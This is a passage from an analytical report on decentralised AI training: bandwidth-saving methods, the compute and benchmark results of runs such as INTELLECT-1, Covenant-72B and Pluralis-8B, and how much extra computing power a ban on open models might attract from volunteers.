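Suppose one weight needs to change by 0.3 in every round, and compression rounds each change to a whole number. Without error feedback, the node sends 0 every time and the weight never moves. With error feedback, the changes it sends over ten rounds add up to the correct total of 3.

The savings multiply. Applied to Epoch AI's example, in which every node has a 60 Mbps connection, they would have this effect:

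| Method | Synchronisations | Time for each | Total time communicating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel, 32 bits | 235,000 | 8.3 days | 5,300 years |
| DiLoCo with 500 inner steps | 470 | 8.3 days | 11 years |
| The same, at 4 bits | 470 | 25 hours | 16 months |
| The same, sending a quarter of the numbers | 470 | 6 hours | 4 months |

The last row is optimistic. If a node sends only the largest changes, it must also identify which weights they belong to. That takes at least 0.8 bits per weight in the model, on top of 1 bit per weight for the changes themselves, so 4 months becomes about 7. Nodes can avoid sending this extra data by using a shared random selection set in advance, but then they no longer send the most useful changes.

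The harm to the model is also harder to estimate when developers combine several methods. Epoch AI notes that many combinations are untested or have been tried only on small models. CocktailSGD, which combines quantisation and sparsification, fine-tuned models of up to 20 billion weights. SparseLoCo adds both to DiLoCo, and Covenant AI has been using it to train a model with 72 billion weights. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 could have been eight times larger on the same connections if Prime Intellect had halved the number of bits again and sent a quarter of the numbers. Because larger models also need more training text, this would have allowed a run with about 64 times the compute.

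### Sending while computing

INTELLECT-1's nodes trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes synchronising, so their processors were idle for roughly a sixth of the run. By Epoch AI's formula, synchronising over a 60 Mbps connection would have taken 44 minutes, and the processors would have been idle for more than half of the run.

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) introduced a way to use this idle time. The nodes divide the model into fragments and synchronise them in turn. With 24 fragments, a node might send one after each step, and so send the whole model every 24 steps. The total traffic is the same, but it is spread out over the steps instead of sent all at once. The node also keeps training while a fragment is being sent, and merges the result a few steps later.

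This helps less than one might expect. Since INTELLECT-1's computing periods were more than five times as long as its exchanges, it might seem that streaming would allow a model five times as large. But a larger model calls for more processors, which finish their steps sooner and leave less time to hide the communication. Epoch AI assumes that, for a model n times as large, communication takes n times as long and the computing period shrinks by a factor of n^0.7. The two are equal when:

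38 ÷ n^0.7 = 7n

The solution is about 2.7, and Epoch AI rounds it down to a model twice as large.

Results from June 2026 are less encouraging for slow connections. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested the overlap without dividing the model into fragments and found almost no benefit over ordinary DiLoCo at low bandwidth. Streaming works well only if the merged result is no more than about five steps old, but an exchange over a slow connection can take as long as hundreds of steps. The overlap also made training unstable. A model with 1.5 billion weights went off course after about 900 steps and never recovered, and it failed even sooner with the settings recommended for streaming. The paper concludes that the fragments are crucial to keeping training stable. Even with fragments, streaming cannot hide communication that takes longer than the computing, and INTELLECT-1's communication would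 have taken longer on home connections.

### Splitting the model between machines

Every method so far requires each node to hold the whole model, which is a more serious problem for hobbyists than bandwidth. Training with a standard optimiser takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because each weight is stored along with a gradient and running averages. A gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory can therefore train a model of at most about 1.5 billion weights. Bandwidth would not be a problem at that size, since a 4-bit exchange every 500 steps would take a little over three minutes. A model the size of DeepSeek V3 would require almost 11 terabytes of fast memory at each site, and anyone who could afford that could also afford a better internet connection.

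To train a larger model on small cards, people have to divide it between them. In pipeline parallelism, each node holds a few of the model's layers. It receives the output of the previous layers, processes it and passes the result to the next node. Corrections then travel back along the same chain. In 2023, Max Ryabinin and colleagues adapted this to slow and unreliable networks with a method they named SWARM. They pointed out that computing grows faster than communication as models get larger. If each layer becomes twice as wide, the nodes send twice as many numbers per token but do four times as much arithmetic, so the processors spend less of their time waiting.

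The traffic is still heavy for a home connection, because the nodes must pass on results at every step instead of saving them up as in DiLoCo. In a model with 8 billion weights, for example, each layer might pass on 4,096 numbers per token. A gaming card holding four of the model's 32 layers could process about 21,000 tokens per second at full speed. For each token, it would have to send those 4,096 numbers forwards and as many corrections backwards, each taking up 16 bits. A 60 Mbps connection could carry only about 460 tokens per second, so the card would be idle about 98 per cent of the time.

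Pluralis Research, Alexander Long's company, addresses this problem with a method it calls Protocol Models. The method forces each layer's output to stay within a small subspace, so the 4,096 numbers can vary together in only a limited set of directions. If there are only 41 independent directions, 41 coordinates are enough to reconstruct all 4,096 numbers. Epoch AI reports that this reduces the data sent between computers by up to 100 times. In the example, that would raise the connection's capacity to about 46,000 tokens per second, more than the card could use. Pluralis has trained an 8-billion-weight model this way, and a 7.5-billion-weight model with volunteers. This is the best evidence that people with ordinary graphics cards can jointly train a model too large for any one of their cards.

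Some models contain many "experts", which are separate groups of weights, and use only a few of them for any token. A network can also split up training by putting different experts on different machines, which researchers proposed for volunteers' computers as early as 2020. Pluralis has experimented with giving each machine a different part of a long text, although the machines then have to exchange information about how the parts relate.

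### Letting other people's machines generate the answers

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread over the internet than the training described so far. Developers use it after the main training to improve a model's reasoning. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and a program scores them. Training then makes answers that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely, and the distance from the average determines how strongly each answer affects the weights. If two out of eight answers are correct, and correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below.

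In reinforcement learning, most of the computing goes into generating answers, and the machines that do this don't have to send gradients. An answer of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes of text, which a home connection can upload in a fraction of a second. These machines also need much less memory than the ones that train the model, because they only run it.

The machines writing answers need new copies of the weights as the model improves. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 32 billion weights would take about 2.4 hours to download at 60 Mbps. Asynchronous reinforcement learning makes this delay tolerable by accepting answers from an older version of the model, often two to five steps behind the current one, so the machines can keep writing answers while the next version downloads. At that speed, though, each step would have to last at least about half an hour to keep the answers within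 five steps of the current model.

Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 nodes wrote answers to help train QwQ-32B, an existing open model from Alibaba. It also discarded every group of eight answers that had all received the same score, because the model learns only from answers whose scores differ from the group's average. The network therefore had to write more answers for each update, which gave the scattered machines an even larger share of the work. Those machines used four times as much compute as the machines that did the training.

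This suits the hobbyists better than training from scratch, since they would already have open models to start from. But it can only build on what the starting model has learned, and it works best on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. Prime Intellect went back to centralised training for its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, which suggests that developers still prefer to train in one place when they can get enough processors there.

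### The efficiency penalty

Adding nodes to a DiLoCo run brings less and less benefit. In the first experiments, a model with 150 million weights reached a perplexity of 14.91 with 16 nodes and 14.96 with 64. Each node took the same number of steps, so the 64 nodes used four times as much data and compute without improving the model. A model that small may have had little left to learn, but the result is a reason not to assume that a thousand volunteers are worth a thousand times as much as one.

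Charles and colleagues made a more careful comparison, keeping the total amount of training text the same however many nodes shared it. Loss, the measure of prediction error that training is meant to reduce, was 3.9 per cent higher with eight nodes than with data-parallel training for their smallest model, which had 35 million weights. It was only 1.1 per cent higher for a model with 2.4 billion weights. They also trained models with 10 billion weights on up to four nodes. Two nodes did slightly better than data-parallel training, and four did 0.29 per cent worse.

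Even these small percentages matter, because a small reduction in loss takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI calculated from the same results that going from one node to eight is equivalent to dividing the compute by about 1.5. If every further eightfold increase in nodes multiplied the penalty by 1.5, a run with 10,000 nodes would need about 6 times as much compute as a centralised run to produce an equally good model.

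The figure of 6 is a rough guess, since Charles and colleagues tested no more than eight nodes. It may be too high for large models. In the formula they fitted, loss is proportional to N^−0.095, where N is the number of weights, and compute rises with N² if the amount of training text grows in proportion to the model. By this measure, the penalty for eight nodes was about 1.5 for a model of 335 million weights and about 1.25 for one of 2.4 billion. On the other hand, the nodes have to share each batch of text, and Charles and colleagues found that the best batch size grows only with about the cube root of the number of nodes. Each node's share therefore shrinks as more join, and will eventually be too small to use a graphics card fully.

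The penalty depends on how many separate copies of the model are in training, not on the number of processors. A hundred universities with a hundred processors each would count as 100 nodes, and the same extrapolation gives them a penalty of about 2.5. Ten thousand hobbyists with one card each would have the full penalty of 6 and be limited to a model that fits on one card, unless they split it. Compression reduces quality further, though apparently not by much. Epoch AI found that INTELLECT-1's reported test results were similar to those of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which Alibaba trained at around the same time with about as much compute. Because the two models differed in size and training data, this is only weak evidence that decentralisation did little harm to quality.

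### Machines that fail and people who cheat

Ordinary DiLoCo still requires every node to finish its inner steps before any can continue, so one slow or broken machine holds up the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) removes this requirement. Each group of processors, or "learner", trains at its own speed and exchanges fragments of the model with a central program. The program combines the learners' updates once a minimum number have arrived, and counts updates from learners that have processed more text more heavily. If there is time to spare, it waits briefly for slower learners. A learner that drops out can collect the current weights when it returns.

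The team tested the system by simulating 1.2 million chips, each of which failed about once a year on average, so a chip failed roughly every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the system spent 88 per cent of its time on useful work. The figure for data-parallel training was 58 per cent, even though it could continue with the remaining chips after a failure. The resulting 5-billion-weight models scored about equally well on tests of language and vision.

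The brief wait for latecomers was important. In another experiment, the team combined two generations of Google's chips, so that the slowest learners were 18 per cent behind the fastest, and added some random variation. When the program waited for all eight learners, they were busy 84 per cent of the time. When it accepted updates from whichever learner finished first, they were always busy, but the average score on vision tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. With the short wait, they were still always busy, and the score was 37.0.

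Another feature would help volunteers by letting computers join for part of a run. The team simulated extra machines that came and went in a daily cycle. With up to four times the usual number of learners, a model of 2 billion weights finished training in 62 per cent of the normal time, with no loss of quality. Data-parallel training with the same extra machines took 80 per cent of the normal time.

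Google DeepMind (2026) has also used the method in practice to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States. The connections between regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which is modest for data centres but at least 33 times the home upload speed in Epoch AI's example. The experiments used at most 16 learners, all built from Google's own chips. Gaming computers vary far more in speed, and thousands of them would put a much greater load on the central program.

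Google can also trust its own machines, whereas strangers on the internet may sabotage a run, as Long pointed out, or invent updates to collect a payment without doing the work. Plain averaging doesn't prevent this. If k nodes take part and one of them knows what the others have sent, it can make the average equal any value X by sending k times X minus the sum of the others' updates. The organisers can limit the size of updates or reject unusual ones, but honest nodes also produce unusual updates when their data differ, and a patient saboteur could keep each false update within the normal range. The organisers could also check some of the work by repeating it, but repeating a tenth would add about a tenth to the run's computation, and even results from honest nodes won't match exactly because of small differences between graphics cards.

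Epoch AI does not expect problems of trust and coordination to prevent large runs in the end, but it bases this on mixed and unreliable hardware, where the engineering has clearly improved, and says little about cheating. Reinforcement learning is probably the safest work to give to strangers, because checking the answer to a mathematics problem usually takes far less computing than finding it. For the main training, the simplest protection is to admit only people the organisers already trust, which limits how many computers they can gather.

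## How much computing power have such runs gathered, and how much could a ban add?

The largest decentralised run so far, Covenant-72B, took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and its contributors used data-centre machines. People contributing a single graphics card each have supplied only about 10²² FLOP to their biggest run. A ban might attract more of them, but their number would have to grow about fiftyfold and stay at that level for half a year to match one cluster that a foundation paid for in 2026.

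### The main runs

The start-up Covenant AI organised the Covenant-72B run through Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network that pays people for AI work. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe it as the largest run of its kind. Covenant AI let people join without approval, unlike the organisers of INTELLECT-1 and Consilience, the two best-known earlier runs.

Pluralis has held three public runs, which it lists on its *What is Agora?* page. Agora is its system for splitting a model between strangers' machines. The paper *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of the second run, including who tried to join. The table also includes Orion-100B, which Cruz presents in *Orion-100B* as a test of a similar system, and Marin 535B, a conventional run for comparison. Where the developers gave no total, the FLOP figure comes from the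 6ND rule.

| Run | Date | Weights | Tokens | FLOP | Machines | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Late 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 approved nodes with 8 H100 chips each | None; donated |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants | Unclear |
| Node0-7.5B (Pluralis) | September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 37 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ | Volunteers | None known |
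| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Up to 20 nodes at a time with at least 8 B200 chips each | Cryptocurrency |
| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | About 60 outside nodes at a time, plus 44 of Pluralis's own | Score and ranking |
| Orion-100B | Mid-2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 48 rented A100 chips in five data centres | Not applicable |
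| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ | Home, cloud and marketplace machines | Unclear |
| Marin 535B (conventional) | August–December 2026 | 535 billion, 23 billion used per token | 18.75 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 792 chips in one cluster | Not applicable |

The number of weights in a model is a poor guide to how much compute its training run used. Orion-100B had more weights than Covenant-72B but used less than 1/700 of the compute, because its organisers stopped the run after two days to save money. At its average speed of 9,000 tokens per second, training on a trillion tokens would have taken three and a half years. Cruz fairly calls the run a proof that the system is viable.

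Other large numbers need the same caution. Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, reports a demonstration with a 176-billion-weight model on four nodes, and the company 0G advertises decentralised training at 107 billion weights but describes its product as a framework, not a model. Neither is a larger completed run than Covenant-72B. The newest volunteer project, CrowdGPT, appeared in December 2026, and its page listed eight contributors when the first reports came out, which is too few, and too early, to say much about demand.

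### How good are the resulting models?

Covenant-72B is the first of these models to perform about as well as a centrally trained model of similar size. Lidin and colleagues tested it alongside two earlier decentralised models and three trained in ordinary clusters. The tests included MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, on which guessing scores 25 per cent; ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions; and HellaSwag, in which a model must pick the sensible continuation of a text.

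| Model | Training | FLOP | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Decentralised | 6 × 10²² | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | Central | 8.4 × 10²² | 41.7 | 45.1 | 76.2 |
| Consilience 40B | Decentralised | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 | 31.1 | 63.7 |
| Covenant-72B | Decentralised | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 |
| K2 65B | Central | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 |
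| Llama 2 70B | Central | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 |

Consilience had nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but did worse on all three tests, and no better than guessing on MMLU, so more compute is evidently not enough to produce a better model. Covenant-72B did much better. It scored about the same as Llama 2 70B, but that doesn't prove that decentralised training is as efficient as ordinary training. Covenant's developers could use data and training methods that Meta didn't have in 2023, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled.

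For hobbyists, the more important issue is how outdated decentralised models are. Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download in July 2023, two years and eight months before the best decentralised model matched it. The newsletter issue *ImportAI 449* (2026) similarly judged that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was a bit old-fashioned for 2026. People who already have a copy of a recent Chinese model would gain nothing by switching to Covenant-72B.

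Pluralis-8B is better evidence on whether unreliable machines damage a model. Avraham and colleagues repeated the first 27,000 of its 60,000 training steps in a data centre, with the same data and the same compression. The error stayed close to the public run's, though slightly lower. Both runs used compression, so the comparison cannot show whether compression did any harm. The comparison also ended before a large group of contributors left at once, around step 40,000. The public run's error was disturbed then, but recovered within a few thousand steps.

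A contest on Bittensor has since produced a better model by a different method. According to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* page, contestants downloaded the current best model, trained it further independently, and submitted the result. If the submitted model was clearly better at predicting a fresh sample of text, it became the new starting point. Over 70 days from 2 June 2026, the organisers ran 2,163 of these comparisons, and the submitted model won 203. The final model has only 8.6 billion weights but scored 75.3 on MMLU.

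This relay needs very little bandwidth. At 16 bits per weight, the whole model is a 17-gigabyte file that takes 38 minutes to download at 60 Mbps. But every contestant needs a machine that can train the whole model, which normally takes about 138 gigabytes of fast memory, and the contest discards the losers' work. The score is also hard to interpret because contestants chose their own data. That data could have included text written by stronger open models, and nobody has documented whether it included benchmark questions. If the contest did depend on text from stronger models, a ban that stopped new ones from appearing would gradually weaken it.

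### Were the contributors hobbyists?

The largest distributed training runs have mostly used data-centre chips. Each INTELLECT-1 node had eight H100s, Nvidia's leading data-centre chips in 2023, and each Covenant-72B node had at least eight of the newer B200s. Cruz estimates that a Covenant-72B node costs about $50 an hour to rent, and concludes that "almost no one can join" a run that requires one. Covenant-72B's published settings imply about 80 days of continuous training, so renting a node for the whole run would have cost about $96,000.

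BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells blockchain services, says Covenant-72B's contributors worked from "home internet connections". The connections may have been no faster than a good home line, since Lidin and colleagues assumed download speeds of 500 Mbps and upload speeds of 110 Mbps. But the machines were not ordinary home equipment. A server with eight B200s can draw about 14 kilowatts, several times what a household socket can supply. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, but no more than 20 could contribute to any one round.

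Pluralis-8B was much more open to hobbyists. Pluralis excluded most data-centre chips and required a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of system memory, and a download speed of at least 200 Mbps. Over 40 days, 330 outside nodes took part. Two high-end gaming cards, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, made up 55 per cent of them, and the rest were workstation cards and the L40S, a data-centre card.

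Many of those gaming cards were probably not in gaming computers. The median node had 504 gigabytes of RAM, which is typical of a server, while a home computer seldom has more than 64. At least half of the 330 nodes were therefore almost certainly not ordinary home machines. Pluralis confirms that its runs combine cards at home with cloud machines and small operators who rent out cards through online marketplaces. The share of gaming cards also fell during the run, to about 40 per cent by late June, and the L40S became the most common card.

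Pluralis itself supplied much of the power. On 19 May, as the run was opening to the public, Pluralis's dashboard showed the company supplying 92 per cent of the computing capacity and contributors 8 per cent. The contributors' share rose to about 44 per cent once all the places were full, assuming that Pluralis's machines were all alike. Pluralis's nodes also held the first and last parts of the model and did all the averaging between copies, so the run could not have continued in that form without the company. Allowing for the layers they trained, contributors supplied a little over 10²² of the run's 3.1 × 10²² FLOP.

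Home computers may be more useful for reinforcement learning, where they only have to generate answers. In Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs*, a group of Macs generated the answers and a single B200 did the training. The model's success rate on questions about biomedical papers rose from 29 to 63 per cent. The gain was large, but it came from improving an existing model on one kind of task.

### One donated cluster outweighs all of them

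Marin began at Stanford University, and its engineers work for the non-profit Open Athena. The project publishes its code, data and training records while its models are still in training. Its 535-billion-weight model relied on a donor rather than many contributors. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) credits a gift of computing time from the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation, the charity of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife. Open Athena expected the main training to finish on 1 December 2026.

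The run uses 11 racks of 72 chips each, and its planned total is about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to a Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). That is more than five times the compute of Covenant-72B and about three times that of all the decentralised runs in the table combined. A team of ten with fewer than 800 chips in one place could therefore use more compute than all the training that people had done over the internet.

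Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) explains why a team would prefer such a cluster. Marin began training an earlier model with 32 billion weights on chips that their owner could reclaim at any time. The error kept jumping, the only full-time employee could not keep up with the repairs, and the project eventually moved to a stable cluster. Hall describes the new run as almost boring. Volunteers' machines would be less reliable than those reclaimable chips, although Agora and similar systems now adjust automatically when machines leave.

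A ban could also take computing power away from open projects such as Marin. If the ban covered its model, Marin could not lawfully publish the weights, and its donor and its cloud provider, CoreWeave, are well-known American organisations with strong reasons to comply. New volunteers would have to replace the computing power lost from donors like this one before open projects gained any.

### Epoch AI's forecast, a year later

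In December 2025, Epoch AI forecast that decentralised training would keep growing but would not catch up with the frontier before 2030. The compute used by the largest decentralised projects had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or 20-fold a year, while frontier training compute was growing about fivefold a year. The largest decentralised runs then used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier runs such as xAI's for Grok 4. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and close in about five and a half years.

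The growth started from a very low base. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a volunteer run from 2021 that took 22 days to do what eight V100s, an older data-centre chip, would have done in a little over three months. The volunteers' combined computing power was therefore equal to about 33 V100s. A 20-fold increase from that level is much easier than the same increase for a network that already uses hundreds of the best chips available.

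Epoch AI thought that the supply of machines would eventually limit growth, and looked for a ceiling in two older networks. Folding@home, the volunteer protein project, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at its peak in 2020. Over 100 days, that would be:

2.43 × 10¹⁸ × 100 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That total is about the scale of GPT-4 and other leading models of 2023 and 2024. But the calculation assumes that a brief peak lasts for 100 days, and that the machines are as good at training as at simulating proteins. Folding@home, the biggest volunteer computing project in history, gives each computer a separate task, so they hardly need to communicate. If decentralisation cut efficiency by a factor of six, as Epoch AI estimated for 10,000 nodes, the effective total would be 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only slightly more than that of Marin's 792 chips.

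Bitcoin sets a higher ceiling because its participants expect a profit. Its machines were making about 943 × 10¹⁸ guesses per second. At roughly $30 million of equipment for every 10¹⁸ guesses per second, they cost about $28 billion. Epoch AI estimated that this much money could build a data centre capable of a 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP training run. Bitcoin's specialised chips can't train a model, so only the spending is comparable. Companies also dominate Bitcoin mining, which makes it poor evidence for what hobbyists would do.

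From these two cases, Epoch AI concluded that the networks could become 30 to 3,000 times bigger and, with longer runs, train models with 50 to 5,000 times as much compute. It expected the rapid growth to last three to six years, but its own figures imply a shorter period. At 20 times a year, a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8, so growth would have to slow or stop well before it closed the gap.

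Growth slowed in 2026. Growth of 20 times a year from Consilience's 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP would have produced a run of about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the end of the year. The actual record, Covenant-72B, used less than twice as much computing power as Consilience, and the runs since March have been much smaller. A single large run can restore the trend, but the forecast now looks too high.

The gap with the frontier has probably widened. Leading laboratories rarely publish their training compute, so the current figure is an extrapolation. If the largest models of 2025 took about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 1,000 times the top of Epoch AI's range for decentralised runs, another year of fivefold growth would bring the largest to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Covenant-72B used about 6,000 times less compute than that.

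The difference in speed is also larger than Epoch AI estimated. It calculated that Covenant AI's network ran at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about a 300th of the speed of a frontier data centre. Lidin and colleagues report that each node processed about 11.8 million tokens in a 21-minute round, and that an average of 16.9 nodes contributed. At 6 × 72 billion FLOP per token, this comes to about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, less than a tenth of Epoch AI's figure. At that speed, the network would be less than a 4,000th as fast as a frontier data centre. Epoch AI may have used the chips' theoretical maximum speed.

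### How many gaming cards would it take?

Suppose that a gaming card does 3 × 10¹³ useful FLOP per second, and that its owner lends it for 8 hours a day over 180 days. This speed is about 15 to 30 per cent of what a good card can do in theory, in line with the 20 per cent or so that Pluralis-8B achieved in the parts of the model that outsiders trained. Each card would contribute:

3 × 10¹³ × 28,800 seconds × 180 days ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP

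A run of 10²⁵ FLOP, about half the scale of the GPT-4 generation, would need about 64,000 cards, or about 390,000 with a sixfold loss of efficiency. The next table applies the same assumptions to other targets. The sixfold loss is too pessimistic for the smaller runs because they would need fewer copies of the model.

| Target | FLOP | Cards with no loss | Cards with a sixfold loss |
|---|---|---|---|
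| Pluralis-8B | 3.1 × 10²² | 200 | 1,200 |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 3,100 | 18,000 |
| Marin 535B | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 17,000 | 104,000 |
| Half of the GPT-4 scale | 10²⁵ | 64,000 | 390,000 |
| Estimated frontier, late 2026 | 3 × 10²⁷ | 19 million | 116 million |

The factor of six assumes about 10,000 copies of the model, so it applies to 390,000 cards only if about 40 cards share each copy. This is plausible, because 40 cards with 24 gigabytes each have enough memory to train a model with roughly 60 billion weights. If the organisers needed more copies, the loss would be greater.

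Volunteers who already owned the cards would still pay for electricity. A card and computer drawing 400 watts would use 576 kilowatt-hours over the 180 days, which costs about $98 at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $38 million for 390,000 people. Doing 10²⁵ FLOP on rented data-centre machines would cost about $33 million, at the rental price Cruz gives and the speed of Covenant-72B's nodes. So a group that could lawfully raise money and rent chips would have no financial reason to pool gaming cards. Pooling would make sense only if volunteers donated the electricity without counting its cost, or if the law stopped the group from renting.

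No run has come close to recruiting these numbers. Pluralis-8B received join requests from 612 internet addresses, less than a hundredth of the 64,000 cards in the most favourable case. It received 3.3 million requests in total, but most were repeat attempts by the same computers while the run was full.

### Would a ban bring people in or scare them off?

Some demand is already unmet. Pluralis limited the run to about 60 outside machines at a time, and 404 of the 612 addresses never got in. Those that did typically waited about six hours, which suggests some commitment, or at least a program that kept retrying. The others usually stopped trying within minutes. Even without a ban, a larger run could have taken perhaps three times as many people.

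Folding@home is the best evidence that a public event can quickly increase the supply of volunteered computing power. When the project began researching the coronavirus in early 2020, its network grew from tens of thousands of machines to hundreds of thousands within weeks. So many people joined that its servers could not prepare work fast enough. Capacity soon fell far below its peak as the sense of emergency faded.

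Supporters of open models might feel similarly about a ban, especially if it came suddenly and they saw it as a favor to the largest AI companies. A quick decline would matter less than it seems, because systems like Agora can replace people who leave. Pluralis-8B kept a steady speed through 669 arrivals and 607 departures. But such a run would need a constant supply of newcomers for months after the ban had left the news.

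In other ways, Folding@home had an easier task. It could use almost any computer, while Pluralis required an expensive graphics card and a fast connection. Folding@home's volunteers were also helping with medical research, whose benefits did not depend on owning the result. People who want their own model have a reason to let others do the work, because if the group publishes the weights, someone who contributed nothing gets the same file as everyone else. Pluralis would avoid this by keeping the complete model from everyone, including contributors.

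Payment solves that problem and has attracted the most computing power so far. Even so, Covenant-72B did not always fill its 20 places, and its developers had to extend the training schedule because participation was lower than expected. Rewards were even more concentrated in the contest that followed, where the owner of the current best model received the entire payout, according to TAO Daily, a cryptocurrency news site.

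A network that depends on payment is vulnerable to a fall in the value of its currency. On 10 April 2026, Sam Dare, Covenant AI's founder, left Bittensor and sold about $10 million of its currency, TAO, accusing a co-founder of the network of controlling it centrally. The price of TAO fell by more than a fifth within hours, according to BlockEden.xyz. Other participants restarted the abandoned projects from the public code, so the network survived the company's departure. They announced a trillion-weight run for May, but the model they produced over the summer, Teutonic-I, had only 8.6 billion weights.

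A ban could do more lasting damage to the currency. Exchanges might refuse to trade it, and investors would have to consider whether they were financing an offence. Many investors want official approval. In April 2026, the investment firm Grayscale was seeking permission from the American financial regulator to list a fund that holds TAO. Bitcoin mining survived a Chinese ban, but miners could move to countries that still welcomed them, and people could still sell the coins.

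The legal risk would also be greater for companies that rent out servers, which have assets, licences and customers to lose and could leave as soon as their lawyers advised it. A person with one gaming card might reasonably expect nobody to notice. A run would therefore probably lose its most powerful contributors first and keep its weakest. For Pluralis-8B, losing the company's own machines alone would have removed more than half of the capacity.

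The outside contributors to Pluralis-8B are a reasonable starting point for estimating how much computing power a ban could add. At the rate they worked, about 60 machines would supply 6 × 10²² FLOP in 180 days. If a ban brought in ten times as many machines, an increase comparable to the surge at Folding@home, they would supply 6 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than training Covenant-72B took. A hundred times as many would supply 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about twice Marin's total, assuming no further loss of efficiency. These estimates are generous because many of the 60 machines were servers running all day.

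A tenfold increase is plausible under a ban that covers only publication, because organisers could still advertise the run, display a ranking and accept help from companies. If taking part were a crime, they would have to recruit thousands of strangers without advertising, and any recruit could report the others.

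## What would users of open models do instead of training their own?

Most users of open models would probably copy existing models, adapt them, or pay for a closed service, because all of these cost far less than training a model jointly. A download takes minutes or hours, and fine-tuning takes about a day. Training a comparable model from scratch would occupy tens of thousands of gaming graphics cards for half a year. Joint training would make sense only for people who reject closed services, and only once their old models are no longer good enough and nobody abroad is publishing better ones.

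### The cheaper options

| Option | Typical cost | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep using weights already downloaded | Electricity | The model never improves |
| Get other weights from a foreign site or a file-sharing network | Minutes or hours of downloading | Some forms of ban would make this illegal, and strangers may have altered the file |
| Fine-tune an old model | About a day on one graphics card | Helps with particular tasks more than with general ability |
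| Move to a closed service | A few dollars per million tokens | The company sets the rules and can withdraw the model |
| Give up | Nothing | The user loses whatever the model was good for |
| Train a new model jointly | Tens of thousands of cards for six months | The result may be worse than the old model |

The order is only approximate. A light user might spend less on a closed service than on the electricity for fine-tuning, while someone who cares about privacy might give up rather than subscribe.

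Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, an open model from April 2025, shows the gap between the first and last rows. At 4 bits per weight it is a 16-gigabyte file, which fits on a good gaming card and takes about 36 minutes to download at 60 Mbps. Alibaba trained it on roughly 36 trillion tokens, so by the 6ND rule the training took about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 15 times as much as Covenant-72B, the largest decentralised run so far. On the earlier assumptions about gaming cards (8 hours a day for 180 days), repeating that training would take about 45,000 cards even if decentralisation caused no loss of efficiency, and their owners would spend about $4.4 million on electricity. Newer methods could probably produce an equally good model with less compute, but downloading one would still be the obvious choice.

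A file from a stranger is riskier than one from Hugging Face, but anyone can easily check whether it is an exact copy of a known model by calculating its hash and comparing it with the one the developer published. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. This check doesn't help with a model of unknown origin.

Fine-tuning needs little hardware because it can leave almost all of the model unchanged. If every weight is trained, a 24-gigabyte graphics card can handle a model of only about 1.5 billion weights. QLoRA, a fine-tuning method, stores the original weights at 4 bits each and never changes them. For each large table of weights, W, it adds two narrow tables, B and A, and trains only those, so the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and B and A are 16 numbers wide, B and A together contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1 per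 cent of W's 16.8 million. QLoRA fine-tuned a 33-billion-weight model on a single 24-gigabyte card, and a 65-billion-weight model in 24 hours on a single 48-gigabyte card.

Fine-tuning on this scale does little for general ability, so it would not let hobbyists catch up with a frontier laboratory.

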